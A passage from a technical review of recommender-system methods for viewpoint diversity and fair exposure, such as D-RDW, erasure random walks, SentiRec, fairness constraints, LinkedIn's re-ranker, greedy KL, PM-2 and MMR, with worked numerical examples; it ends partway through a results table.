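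Sparse graphs cause a different problem. Heitz and colleagues ran D-RDW on NeMig, a collection of German news about migration, whose readers had clicked six articles on average, compared with 112 in the Danish data. Three hops did not reach enough articles to make a list of 20, so the researchers used five. Longer walks reach people who have less in common with the original reader, so the walk probabilities predict that reader's interests less well. The solver still enforces the target whatever the probabilities are, but the researchers had to cut the sentiment target from four kinds of article to two because the data did not support a finer division.

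The solver uses every label without checking it. If the software wrongly files a story about a foreign politician under the opposition, that story takes one of the opposition's three places and keeps out a real opposition article. The mistake is easy to correct because the next list will use the new label. Li and colleagues estimate that D-RDW used less than a twentieth of the energy of the neural models they compared it with.

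### Filters for shared issues and equal exposure

Heitz and colleagues' software also includes two simpler algorithms that filter articles according to a target. Researchers first used both in studies with readers.

Political Diversity (PLD) follows the participatory model. It builds a shared set of articles on key issues for all users, so a football reader and a politics enthusiast might both get articles on the carbon tax, pensions and school funding. Exposure Diversity (EPD) follows the deliberative model and gives viewpoints equal exposure, for example by balancing political parties.

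PLD gives readers a shared set of issues, which ensures that they hear about the carbon tax but does not guarantee that they see the case against it. EPD could give two readers the same party balance on entirely different issues, leaving them little to discuss with each other. PLD also requires someone to decide what the key issues are, and a government that wanted to keep attention off its tax would have a strong interest in that decision.

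To use EPD, an outlet has to decide what counts as exposure. Heitz and colleagues give the example of a target of 50 mentions of party A and 50 of party B. If the software counts every appearance of a party's name, one long profile that names a party ten times counts as much as ten articles that name it once each. If it counts articles, a passing reference counts as much as the profile.

### Random walks with erasure

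Paudel and Bernstein (2021), in *Random Walks with Erasure*, describe a method with no target shares and no labels for what articles contain. When a walk arrives at an article, the software erases a fraction of its probability and returns that amount to the reader, where a new round of walks begins. The rounds continue until there is almost nothing left to return. Each round divides the remaining amount in the same proportions as the first, so the final score has a simple form:

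Score of article j = Pⱼ(1 − Qⱼ) / Σ Pᵢ(1 − Qᵢ)

Here Pⱼ is the ordinary walk probability, Qⱼ is the fraction that the software erases at article j, and the sum runs over all articles. Whoever sets the values of Qⱼ decides which articles benefit.

One version, RWE-D, sets Q = 1 − 1/d^β, where d is the number of people linked to the article and β is a tuning parameter. With β = 0.5, an article with 100 readers keeps a tenth of its walk probability and an article with four readers keeps half. This favours little-read articles regardless of their content, so a column supporting the carbon tax benefits as much as an equally little-read one opposing it.

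Another version, RWE-B, is meant to bridge political camps. It places readers and articles on a left-to-right scale and computes the similarity of their positions, from 0 to 1. For an article on the other side from the reader, the erased fraction equals this similarity. For all other articles, Paudel and Bernstein fix it at 0.9. If the scale runs from −1 to 1 and the reader is at −0.5, an opposing article at 0.1 keeps 30% of its walk probability, one at 0.9 keeps 70%, and an article on the reader's own side keeps 10%. These figures leave out a further tuning parameter.

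Paudel and Bernstein base the method on the expectation that readers are more receptive to views that differ from their own but are not too far away, yet the formula gives the biggest advantage to the most distant opponent. Only the walks can moderate this, since few short walks lead from one extreme to the other.

The software finds the positions that best explain who shared what on Twitter during a campaign, on the assumption that people mostly share links close to their own position. This can work better than labelling whole outlets. The Daily Telegraph backed Brexit, for example, but its report that Nigel Farage had called a Leave campaign pledge a mistake was popular with Remain supporters. However, the method treats every share as an endorsement, so if the carbon tax's opponents share the minister's interview to mock it, the software will place the interview on their side.

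A single left-right scale also suits some disputes better than others. The estimated positions of politicians and other prominent accounts correlated at 0.93 with earlier estimates for the 2016 US election but only 0.50 for the Brexit referendum. Paudel and Bernstein explain that the referendum did not divide people along the usual lines. The low figure may therefore reflect the earlier estimates' poor fit to Brexit more than an error in the new ones.

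Erasure cannot help an article that the walks never reach, because its walk probability is zero. If supporters and opponents of the tax never click on the same articles, no walk can cross from one camp to the other. Paudel and Bernstein accept that the method has trouble without "bridge users" who have links to both sides. Li and colleagues object that editors have no direct control over the kind of diversity they get. An editor can't specify three opposition articles, for instance, as they can with D-RDW.

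### Articles from opposed readers

Earl, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Political Coordinates*, adapt collaborative filtering to start with people whose politics are opposed to the reader's.

Earl and colleagues' system first converts each article's title and description into a series of numbers. A neural network then splits this information into two halves, and training pushes information that predicts the article's political label into one half and keeps it out of the other. Some earlier systems discarded the political half to make recommendations less partisan. This one keeps it and builds a profile of each reader by averaging it over the articles they have read, giving more weight to the ones they liked most. The reader's "political coordinates" are the distances between this profile and nine reference readers, each typical of one political group in a Pew survey of Americans.

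To predict how everyone would rate a given article, the system calculates

x̂ = h₁F(h₂N + h₃N² + h₄N³ + h₅N⁴)x

where x holds the existing ratings of the article. The matrix N links each person to the eight people with the most similar pattern of coordinates, and F links each person to the eight with the most opposed pattern. Ratings thus travel through groups of like-minded people before crossing to a reader on the other side. The system recommends the ten unread articles with the highest predicted ratings.

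The system fits the weights h₁ to h₅ separately for each reader, so that its predictions match the ratings of ten articles the reader chose to read. This training has no normative goal, and it may counteract the choice of neighbours, which is the only step that does have one.

A clear advantage of political coordinates over a click graph is that the system can compare two people who have never read the same article. Such pairs are common in news because articles go out of date quickly. The system still cannot recommend an article until somebody has read it, whereas D-RDW can link a new article to readers through its text.

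Earl and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated readers. On a scale from −2 (very liberal) to 2 (very conservative), its recommendations differed from a reader's history on the same topic by 1.64 points on average, compared with 1.00 for recommendations based on similar readers. The simulated click rate fell from 64% to 41%. Earl and colleagues treat a low click rate as a sign of success because it means the system is finding articles outside the reader's usual range, but readers do not encounter the arguments in articles they skip.

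The system's choice of opponents depends on who else uses the site. The most consistent liberals made up 20% of the simulated readers, and the system may have picked them as opponents especially often. Every other group got lists that leaned slightly left on average, including two groups of Democrats already on the left. On a site where most readers support the carbon tax, the same mechanism could leave many supporters with few opposing views.

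The recommendations also depend on the method of finding opponents. When the researchers found opponents by comparing ordinary ratings instead of political coordinates, core conservatives got 107 recommendations about technology, all from outlets with the most liberal label. With the coordinates, they got 46, which leaned left on average but varied in position.

All these results rely on labels that AllSides gave to whole outlets. The Telegraph's report on Farage would count as conservative simply because of where it appeared, so the system might offer it to a Remain supporter as an opposing view.

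### Penalties in the training loss

*SentiRec* is an early model that trains on diversity directly. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2020) worried that people who read mostly negative news would be shown more and more of it. In their MSN News data, positive and negative articles were almost equally common, but negative ones attracted more clicks and the average reader's history was negative.

The model builds a numerical profile of each article from its title and a profile of each reader from past articles. Multiplying the two profiles together gives a click score, ŷ. Separate software, which looks up words in lists of positive and negative terms, rates each article's tone from −1 to 1. For every article in training, the model incurs the penalty

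p = max(0, s̄ × s × ŷ)

where s̄ is the average tone of the reader's past articles and s is the tone of the new one. Take a reader with an average of −0.4 and a negative article at −0.5 with a click score of 2. The penalty is 0.4, and training can reduce it by lowering the click score. A positive article at 0.5 with the same click score makes the product negative, so there is no penalty. Click scores can also be negative. If the positive article scored −2, the penalty would be 0.4 again, and training would push its score up.

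The full loss has three parts:

L = L_click + λL_tone + μL_diversity

The first part rewards the model for scoring a clicked article above four that the reader saw but did not click. The second trains the article profiles to predict tone, and the third is the average penalty. Wu and colleagues set λ to 0.4 and μ to 10.

This penalty only discourages recommendations with the same sentiment as the reader's history, so a reader with a negative history could get an entirely positive list without any penalty. If a reader's history is half strongly negative and half strongly positive, its average sentiment is near zero, so the penalty almost disappears and the model can recommend whatever gets clicks. Wu and colleagues say they want variety over the long term and do not require it in every list.

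Wu and colleagues reported that SentiRec made recommendations more diverse in sentiment with no loss of accuracy. In 2022, Sertkan, Althammer and colleagues failed to reproduce that result in *Diversifying Sentiments in News Recommendation*. They had neither the original code nor the data, so they rebuilt SentiRec and trained it on different MSN News logs. It was not significantly more accurate than the standard models, and some of those models recommended articles that differed more in tone from readers' histories. Using a newer sentiment model did not help. Readers in the new data had clicked only about seven articles each, against 49 in the original, so the average tone of their histories may have been too unreliable to guide recommendations. SentiRec's lists did vary more in tone than those of most of the other models, although its penalty does not compare the articles in a list with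 one another.

Later work moved the norm back out of the training. Iana, Glavaš and Paulheim (2023), in *Train Once, Use Flexibly*, point out that a goal built into the loss needs a new round of training whenever somebody changes it. Their system, MANNeR, trains one component to recognise articles that suit a reader's history and a separate component for each further property, such as topic or tone. These components learn only which articles are alike in that respect. When the system ranks articles, it combines their scores:

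Score = content score + λ × similarity score

A positive λ favours articles that resemble the reader's history in the chosen property, and a negative one favours articles that differ. Suppose the pro-tax column has a content score of 1.2 and a tone similarity of 1.0, while a calm explainer has 0.9 and −0.5. The column ranks first when λ is 0, but when λ is −0.5 its total drops to 0.70 and the explainer's rises to 1.15. The publisher could set λ as a matter of policy, or let each reader set it, as would suit the liberal model.

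*Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* adds a component for news frames to this system. Readers got up to 50% more exposure to frames they had not clicked before. But the component learns from the frame classifier's labels, so if the classifier often mistakes articles about cost for articles about morality, the component will learn to group the two. Correcting the labels would have no effect until somebody retrained the component, whereas D-RDW would use the corrected labels immediately.

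*End-to-end Learnable Diversity-aware News Recommendation* (2022) describes a model that learns to balance relevance against diversity without a normative objective. It defines diversity descriptively, as the distance in meaning between articles.

### Rewards

Reinforcement learning suits news in one respect, because a program can learn from a series of visits and does not have to balance every list separately. Kingenga and Wa Nkongolo (2026), in *Improving News Recommendations through Hybrid Sentiment Modelling and Reinforcement Learning*, use a common method called Q-learning. It keeps a running estimate, Q, of how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation, and updates it after every step:

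Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the situation, a is the action, r is the reward, and s′ and a′ are the next situation and the actions available in it. The learning rate α controls how fast the estimate changes, and γ controls how much later rewards count. In Kingenga and Wa Nkongolo's system, the situation is the probability that an article is negative, neutral or positive, and each action recommends news of one of these kinds. The system uses sentiment as an input, but the reward it learns to maximise is engagement, such as clicks or reading time.

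A normative version would need only a different reward. For example, a reader might have seen eight articles in favour of the carbon tax and two against when the program recommends another one against. Suppose the program's current estimate for that action is 0.5, the best estimate for the next step is also 0.5, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. If the reward is a click and the reader ignores the article, r is 0 and the estimate falls to 0.495. If the reward is 1 for bringing the reader's overall mix closer to an even split, the estimate rises to 0.595. With this second reward, the program would learn to recommend articles against the tax until the mix was even, whether or not the reader clicked.

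Other systems keep engagement or relevance in the reward. According to Kingenga and Wa Nkongolo, a recommender called DRN rewards clicks and return visits. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* describes another, D²RL, that rewards relevance and diversity. D²RL treats diversity as dissimilar content and does not tie it to a democratic or editorial goal.

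Labelling errors would matter more if the reward were purely normative. Kingenga and Wa Nkongolo check their system's recommendations against sentiment labels from the same model that supplies its input, so a recommendation based on a wrong label could count as a success. A system rewarded according to party labels could score well by recommending articles that mention the opposition only in passing, especially if the reward also included clicks and those articles attracted more of them.

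## Models trained for fair exposure

A fairness target usually governs how much exposure each supplier of content gets, rather than the mix of viewpoints each reader sees. Suppose the news site also carries articles from two regional newspapers, A and B, and pays them for each click. If readers like A's articles slightly better, a ranking by predicted clicks puts A above B on every visit, and a small difference in appeal becomes a large difference in income. Musicians, landlords and job seekers face the same problem on other platforms. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a recommender as both filtering information for users and allocating exposure to creators.

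Fairness can also be owed to users. *Looking for Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2025) proposes guaranteeing every user a minimum level of diversity and measuring it for each user, because a good average could hide some very narrow lists. Spreading exposure more widely can make users' treatment less equal. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) cites evidence that increasing diversity across a whole platform substantially increases disparity among its users.

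Most of the technical work concerns suppliers and applies one of two standards. Equal exposure gives every supplier or group the same amount, while merit-based exposure gives each exposure in proportion to its relevance, meaning the share of users who would find its items relevant. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, defend the merit standard. They see a case for equal exposure when the relevance scores may have biases that nobody can correct, or when the list does not answer a query, as with the candidates on an election website.

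### Measuring exposure

Researchers commonly estimate exposure from position alone, with a weight of 1 / log₂(rank + 1). This is the gentler discount that Vrijenhoek and colleagues considered for RADio. The first four positions have weights of 1, 0.631, 0.5 and 0.431. If each newspaper supplies two articles for a list of four, their total exposure depends on the order:

| Order | Newspaper A | Newspaper B |
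|---|---|---|
| AABB | 1.631 | 0.931 |
| ABBA | 1.431 | 1.131 |
| BAAB | 1.131 | 1.431 |
| ABBA for half of readers, BAAB for the rest | 1.281 | 1.281 |

With AABB, B gets 43% less exposure than A. No fixed order gives them equal exposure, and even ABBA leaves B with 21% less. Alternating between ABBA and BAAB makes their average exposure equal, which is why systems for fair exposure usually randomise or rotate their rankings. *A Theoretical Framework for Risk Analysis of Stochastic Rankers* (2026) uses the TREC Fair Ranking track, a research competition, for its experiments. One task in the track requires 100 ranked lists for each query.

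The weights only estimate attention. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites findings that items that stand out visually attract more attention than their position predicts. A striking photograph on one of A's articles could upset the balance in the table.

How the developer calculates a supplier's exposure also matters. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026) sums exposure over all of a supplier's items, so an equal split gives a newspaper with two articles as much exposure as one with 200. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the average per item, so under an equal split the larger newspaper gets 100 times as much total exposure as the smaller one.

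### Constraints on exposure

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, illustrate the problem with six applicants for a software job. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Ranking by relevance puts all the men first. The groups differ by only 0.03 in average relevance, but the women get 45% less exposure under the position discount above. (Singh and Joachims print 30%, which does not match their own formula.)

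Their method chooses a set of probabilities instead of a single order. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that article i appears in position j, uᵢ the article's relevance and vⱼ the weight of the position. A solver maximises

Σᵢ Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼ

on condition that the probabilities for each article and for each position add up to 1. The developer then adds a fairness constraint. If E(A) is the average exposure of A's articles and U(A) is their average relevance, the two standards are

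- equal exposure: E(A) = E(B)
- exposure in proportion to merit: E(A) / U(A) = E(B) / U(B)

The software converts the resulting probabilities into a set of fixed rankings and draws one for each reader. Singh and Joachims recommend tying the draw to the reader's identity, so that a reader who repeats a search sees the same order. As with D-RDW, only the solver applies the norm.

Suppose 80% of readers would find each of A's articles relevant and 70% would find each of B's relevant. Ranking by relevance gives AABB, so A gets 75% more exposure than B, although only 14% more readers would find its articles relevant. To meet the merit standard, the site can show ABBA to 78% of readers and BAAB to the other 22%, which gives A an exposure of 1.366 and B 1.195. This lowers the solver's objective by 1.4%, compared with 1.8% for equal exposure.

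Equal exposure reduces the total by much more when readers want one supplier's articles far more than the other's. If only 2% of readers wanted B's articles, equal exposure would reduce the total by 21%. The merit standard would then be impossible to meet in a list of four, because it requires A to get 40 times B's exposure and even the order AABB gives A only 1.75 times as much. To meet it, the site would have to be allowed to leave B's articles out of some lists.

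Singh and Joachims also define a constraint on clicks, which they model as exposure multiplied by relevance. Under the merit standard, a supplier whose articles are more relevant therefore benefits twice, from better positions and from a higher click rate. In the example with 80% and 70%, A would get 31% more clicks than B. The click constraint instead requires each supplier's click rate to be proportional to its relevance. When all of a newspaper's articles are equally relevant, as here, this means equal exposure.

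Singh and Joachims tested the method on 25 news articles from two sources, and the choice of standard clearly affected the ranking. Ranking by relevance placed the second source's first article fifth. Requiring equal exposure moved it up to first or second place, but the merit constraint changed almost nothing because the original ranking already nearly met it.

### Fairness over many rankings

A random draw is fair on average, but one supplier can still have a run of bad luck. Biega and colleagues keep a running account for each individual supplier and correct it as they go. Aᵢ is the attention that supplier i has received so far and Rᵢ is the relevance it has accumulated, both on the same scale. Unfairness is the sum of the gaps:

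Unfairness = Σᵢ |Aᵢ − Rᵢ|

For each new list, a solver finds the order that minimises this sum while keeping a set fraction of the list's original quality.

Suppose two flats compete for the single place in each list, with 60% of the relevance belonging to the first flat and 40% to the second. The first flat gets the place in the first list, which puts it 0.4 above its fair share and the second flat 0.4 below. Giving the first flat the next place as well would raise unfairness to 1.6, while giving it to the second flat would lower unfairness to 0.4, so the second flat gets it. If the solver continues this way, after five lists the first flat has had three places and the second two, and unfairness is zero.

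With thousands of suppliers, exposure takes much longer to balance. Biega and colleagues tested the method on Airbnb listings, using guests' ratings as relevance and assuming that only the top listing gets any attention. Without a quality limit, unfairness returned almost to zero once per full cycle of listings, which in Boston meant every 3,944 rankings. A news article would be out of date long before its turn came. A site could balance exposure across newspapers instead of articles, but Biega and colleagues point out that larger organisations would then get more exposure, and say that whether this is fair is a policy question.

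Minimum quality requirements can also prevent any correction to exposure. On an artificial list where relevance fell exponentially with rank, the solver left the ranking unchanged even when it had to keep only half of the original quality.

Chinta, Tran and Katukuri (2026), in *FARE*, apply a similar running account to financial content at JPMorganChase. Contracts or business aims set each category's target share of the top position, so the targets are not always normative, but the method would work equally well with normative ones. If a category has a target of 20% and has had only 12% so far, the software raises its score. The increase is larger when the click model's prediction is uncertain, because departing from it is then likely to lose fewer clicks. Chinta and colleagues also trained two neural networks to make the adjustments, but this simple rule came closer to the target shares.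 They tested all three methods on synthetic data and on logs from a video app, without live users and with no more than ten categories.

### Penalties during training

A solver or a re-ranker needs to know which group every candidate belongs to. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, knew this for only a small percentage of items in a large recommender at Google. They therefore trained the model with a fairness penalty, which requires group labels only for the training examples.

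Beutel and colleagues' measure uses pairs of items from different groups in which the user clicked one and ignored the other. Pairwise accuracy is how often the model had ranked the clicked item higher. If it is 80% when users click A's articles and 60% when they click B's, the model is ranking B's articles too low even for people who want them. To avoid rewarding clickbait, they compare only items that led to similar engagement after the click. They collected the pairs by showing two randomly chosen items in second and third place, in random order, for a small share of requests.

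The training loss adds a penalty to the usual prediction error:

L = L_prediction + |Corr(lead, group)|

The lead is the clicked item's score minus the ignored item's score, and the group is coded as +1 if the clicked item belongs to B and −1 if it belongs to A. In an example with four pairs, the clicked item leads by 0.3 and 0.1 in the two pairs where users clicked an item from A, and trails by 0.1 and 0.3 in the two where they clicked one from B. The correlation between lead and group is −0.89, so the penalty is 0.89. If training raises the leads of the clicked B items to 0.3 and 0.1 as well, the penalty falls to zero.

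Beutel and colleagues studied a sensitive group that made up about 0.2% of items. Before they added the penalty, pairwise accuracy was 35.6% higher for other items than for the group's. The penalty cut that gap to 2.6%, partly by lowering accuracy on the other items. Most live tests found no change in overall engagement, but the group was so small that even a large effect would be hard to detect.

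The old model had already exposed the two groups at about the rate users clicked on them, so it roughly met a merit standard. The new model gave one group more exposure than its clicks would justify, so that people who wanted those items could find them. This made it fairer than the old model by the pairwise measure but less fair by the merit standard.

More recent methods penalise exposure directly. *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* (2025) describes a loss of the form

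L = L_ranking + C × ½[E(A) − E(B)]²

where C sets the importance of fairness. In the example with two newspapers, AABB adds 0.061C to the loss and ABBA adds 0.011C, so the model has a reason to prefer ABBA unless AABB reduces the ranking loss by more than 0.050C.

A fixed ranking is difficult to train on, because a small change in an article's score either leaves its position unchanged or moves it suddenly. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) defines exposure as an average over the rankings a randomised system might produce. That average changes gradually as the scores change, and a developer can reward the system for bringing exposure close to any chosen distribution.

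### Re-ranking at LinkedIn

LinkedIn added a fairness norm to Recruiter, its tool for finding job candidates. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) explain in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* that the target for each search was the gender mix of everyone who met the recruiter's criteria. If 40% of those candidates were women, about 40% of the results should be women, however far down the list the recruiter read.

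If a group's target share is p, the first k results must contain at least p × k (rounded down) and at most p × k (rounded up) of its members. The algorithm fills the list from the top. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the next place goes to that group's highest-scoring candidate. Otherwise, it goes to the highest scorer from any group still below its maximum. With a target of 40% women and a model that scores every man higher than every woman, the first five places go to a man, a man, a woman, a man and a woman.

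In 2018, LinkedIn tested this ranking for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users, half of whom received it. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. Geyik and colleagues measured the shortfall by taking the logarithm of each gender's actual share divided by its target share and recording the lower value. In the top 100 results, this averaged −0.259 with the old ranking and −0.011 with the new one, so the under-represented gender's share rose from about 77% of its target to 99%. Recruiters sent about as many messages as before and received about as many positive replies. LinkedIn then introduced the ranking for all Recruiter users worldwide.

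A representative list can still give unequal exposure. In the list of five, the women get 35% less exposure each than the men, because the algorithm gives them the lowest places the rule allows. The gap narrows to 27% in a list of ten. The target also depends on who meets the search criteria, so if a recruiter asks for ten years of unbroken employment, the rule will reproduce whatever imbalance that requirement creates.

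Geyik and colleagues chose re-ranking over training partly because it works with any model and can run after all the other business rules. *Fairness in Ranking* describes the opposite view of re-ranking's disadvantages.

 That survey, from 2021, reports that building fairness into training usually costs less accuracy than re-ranking does.

### Newer comparisons

*FairDiverse* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit of 28 methods for fairness and diversity. In lists of 20 video games, re-ranking methods spread recommendations more evenly across game categories, with Gini coefficients of 0.13 to 0.55, compared with 0.62 to 0.69 for methods that act during training (lower is more even). However, the two sets of methods started from different base models and used different measures of accuracy, so the gap may not come from the fairness methods alone.

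The comparison in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* is better controlled. Li, Feng and colleagues tested four training methods and four re-ranking methods on data about video games, Amazon products and beer, with two base models. They tuned every method to keep about 90% of its base model's accuracy. In all six combinations of dataset and base model, a re-ranking method made exposure most equal, as measured by the Gini coefficient. Some training methods made exposure less equal than using no fairness method. On the Amazon data, for example, two of them raised the coefficient from 0.45 to about 0.7.

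The fairest method also depends on the measure. Li, Feng and colleagues use the generalised entropy index (GEI), a family of inequality measures from welfare economics with an adjustable parameter. If e is a supplier's exposure and μ is the average exposure, two members of the family are

- GEI(0) = average of ln(μ / e)
- GEI(2) = ½ × [average of (e / μ)² − 1]

GEI(0) responds most to suppliers with almost no exposure, and GEI(2) to those with a great deal. They can rank the same two results in opposite orders:

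| Shares of exposure for four suppliers | GEI(0) | GEI(2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 15%, 15%, 15%, 55% | 0.19 | 0.24 |

In the beer data, for example, the method FairRec did best on GEI(0) with one base model, while the method ElasticRank did best on GEI(2) with the same model. A platform worried about neglected breweries would choose FairRec, while one worried about a few dominant breweries would choose ElasticRank. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) examines measures of fairness to individual items and finds limitations in all of them, some of which make scores hard to interpret or compare.

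These benchmarks use past data, and live evidence about fairness is still scarce. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of systems that retrain on their own results, found that 54% of studies measured only performance. Live tests and industry studies were the most likely to rely on performance measures.

Ordinary live tests are also poor at detecting benefits to suppliers. LinkedIn divided recruiters into two groups, but the same job seeker could appear in searches by both, so the test could not show whether the new ranking improved job seekers' prospects. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes a design that divides users and creators together, which lets researchers compare creators under the old and new systems.

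Some platforms hope that fair exposure will keep suppliers from leaving. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) argues that giving people fair exposure does not necessarily make them stay, and recommends optimising retention directly. This is a good argument against using fairness to retain suppliers, but it does not apply to a platform that believes it owes them fair exposure.

### Conflicts with viewpoint diversity

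Singh and Joachims distinguish fairness from diversity by who benefits. Conventional diversification serves the user, whereas fairness gives rights to the items or the people behind them. Normative diversity serves public debate, so it can conflict with fairness to suppliers even when both are normative goals.

Suppose newspaper A supports a carbon tax, newspaper B opposes it, and a news site shows each reader two articles. If half of the readers get two articles from A and the other half get two from B, the newspapers receive equal exposure, but no reader sees both sides. The site could instead give every reader one article for the tax and one against, always from the same two large newspapers. Each reader's list would then be balanced, but smaller newspapers with equally good articles would get no exposure.

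Equal exposure for newspapers sometimes rules out equal exposure for views. If nine newspapers support the tax and one opposes it, equal exposure for newspapers gives the opposing view 10% of the total. A deliberative editor who wants equal space for both views would have to give the opposing newspaper nine times as much exposure as each of the others. A solver given both constraints would find no set of lists that meets them, so the site would have to relax one of the norms or find more newspapers that oppose the tax.

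## Re-ranking by norms alone

A publisher can follow a norm without replacing or retraining its click-trained model. In fully norm-aware re-ranking, it takes the model's candidate list and uses only a normative target to choose which candidates the reader sees and in what order. Clicks still influence the result indirectly, since they determined which articles became candidates.

University of Zurich researchers compared their random-walk system, D-RDW, which uses a solver, with three re-rankers: greedy KL, PM-2 and MMR. These re-rankers come from film recommendation and text search. All three fill the list one place at a time, but only two aim at a target.

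### Greedy KL

*Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) starts with a user who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films, and a model trained for accuracy that recommends ten romances. That can be the most accurate list. In the film ratings Steck used, the most popular film in a genre is about 2.1 times as likely to be chosen within that genre as the tenth most popular. This user is 2.33 times as likely to pick romance as action, so even the tenth most popular romance is a more likely choice than the most popular action film.

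Steck's remedy measures how far the list is from the user's usual mix, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(g) ln[p(g) / q̃(g)], where q̃(g) = 0.99 q(g) + 0.01 p(g)

Here p(g) is the target share of genre g and q(g) is its share of the list. Mixing a little of the target into q keeps the divergence finite when the list omits a genre. The divergence is very sensitive to small shares. Giving a genre 1% of the list when its target is 2% increases the divergence about 20 times as much as giving it 49% when its target is 50%. This sensitivity would also suit an editor worried about small parties being left out.

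The software then looks for the list that maximises

(1 − λ) × total predicted score − λ × KL

Checking every possible list would take too long, so the re-ranking method starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the film that most improves the total score. Steck proves that this greedy method achieves at least 63% of the best possible value for a closely related objective. The guarantee also holds for the first five or ten films of a longer list.

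In Steck's version, the user's own history sets the target, so the goal is not normative. In the Zurich version, the operator supplies the target instead, and the algorithm selects the articles that best achieve it, according to Informfully's *Re-ranker Selection*, a guide to the Zurich software. The formula also omits the predicted score, as if λ were 1.

Suppose the news site wants a list of four articles, two that mention no party, one that mentions the government and one that mentions the opposition. The click model has supplied six candidates for the football reader:

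| Candidate | Party mentioned | Click score |
|---|---|---|
| Match report | None | 0.40 |
| Transfer rumours | None | 0.35 |
| Finance minister's column on the carbon tax | Government | 0.30 |
| Report on tax rebates | Government | 0.20 |
| Opposition leader's speech against the tax | Opposition | 0.10 |
| Opposition's alternative budget | Opposition | 0.05 |

Click scores alone would select the first four and leave out the opposition. Greedy KL calculates what the divergence would be after adding each kind of article, and picks the lowest:

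| Place | If no party | If government | If opposition | Article chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 3.11 | 3.11 | Match report |
| 2 | 1.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | Finance minister's column |
| 3 | 0.94 | 1.11 | 0.06 | Opposition leader's speech |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.17 | Transfer rumours |

The formula gives two articles with the same label the same score, and for second place it also scored the government and the opposition equally. This example breaks ties by click score, so the minister appears above the opposition leader and the alternative budget never appears. An outlet that wanted clicks to have less influence could break ties by recency or at random.

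Greedy KL has the advantage of ordering the list, while D-RDW's solver only chooses its contents. The greedy method keeps the growing list close to the target, so the opposition leader's speech comes third here instead of last. But it never revises a choice. With separate targets for party and tone, an early pick could use up the only article that would have satisfied both later on, whereas a solver considers the whole list at once.

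### PM-2

Dang and Croft (2012), in *Diversity by Proportionality*, treat the places in a list as seats in a parliament. They wanted the results of an ambiguous web search to cover each of its possible meanings in proportion to its popularity, and adapted the Sainte-Laguë method, which New Zealand uses in its elections. For every seat, each party gets the quotient

Q = v / (2s + 1)

where v is its votes and s is the number of seats it already has. The party with the highest quotient wins the seat.

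The Zurich party target can serve as the votes. Articles that mention no party get 40 votes, and the four political groups get 15 each. The first place goes to an article without a party, which lowers that group's quotient to 13.3. This is below 15, so the next four places go to one article from each political group. Three more articles without a party follow, then another four political ones, and so on. After 20 places, the list has eight articles without a party and three from each political group, which matches the target exactly. A reader who stops after five headlines has seen one from every political group.

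This calculation assumes that each article belongs to one group. PM-2 also handles articles that belong to several. Once a seat has gone to group k, the software chooses the article d that maximises

λ × Qₖ × P(d|k) + (1 − λ) × Σ Qᵢ × P(d|i)

where P(d|k) is the estimated probability that the article is relevant to group k and the sum covers all the other groups. If the opposition wins the seat and the list is also short of positive articles, a cheerful opposition article can beat a gloomy one. The chosen article then takes up a fraction of the seat for each group it belongs to.

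The method depends on good labels. Dang and Croft tested it on 98 web searches and scored how proportional the results were on a scale from 0 to 1. PM-2 improved the score by only 0.02 where the software was worst at matching pages to meanings, compared with 0.14 where the software was best. Unreliable party labels would limit the method in the same way on a news site.

### MMR

Maximal marginal relevance, or MMR, is older. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed it to reduce repetition in search results and summaries. At each step, the software picks the article with the highest value of

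λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the most similar article already chosen

In the Zurich experiments, two articles are similar if they have the same party and sentiment labels. The MMR formula doesn't include target shares, so it spreads the list across all the labels even if the editors want 40% of articles to mention no party.

MMR's formula also includes relevance, and its weight, λ, can determine whether the norm has any effect. In the six-candidate example, suppose two articles count as completely similar if they have the same party label and completely different otherwise. With λ = 0.5, MMR produces the same list as greedy KL. With λ = 0.95, it chooses the match report, the minister's column, the transfer rumours and the report on tax rebates, leaving out the opposition. Only greedy KL and PM-2 always re-rank by the norm alone, as MMR does so only if λ is zero.

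### The Zurich comparison

Li and colleagues started with three neural models, LSTUR, NPA and NRMS, which predict clicks from the text of the articles a reader has opened. LSTUR combines a long-term and a short-term profile of the reader, while NPA and NRMS learn which words and past articles to weight most heavily. The researchers applied each re-ranker to each model to make lists of 20 articles for the 15,339 test users in EB-NeRD, the Danish dataset. Greedy KL and PM-2 used the same party and sentiment targets as D-RDW.

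In the results below, party dissimilarity is the share of article pairs in a list whose two articles belong to different party groups. In a list that meets the target, 150 of the 190 pairs differ, a share of 0.789. Ranges cover the three neural models.

| Method | Party Gini | Party dissimilarity | Sentiment Gini | Fragmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.250 | 0.789 | 0.133 | – |
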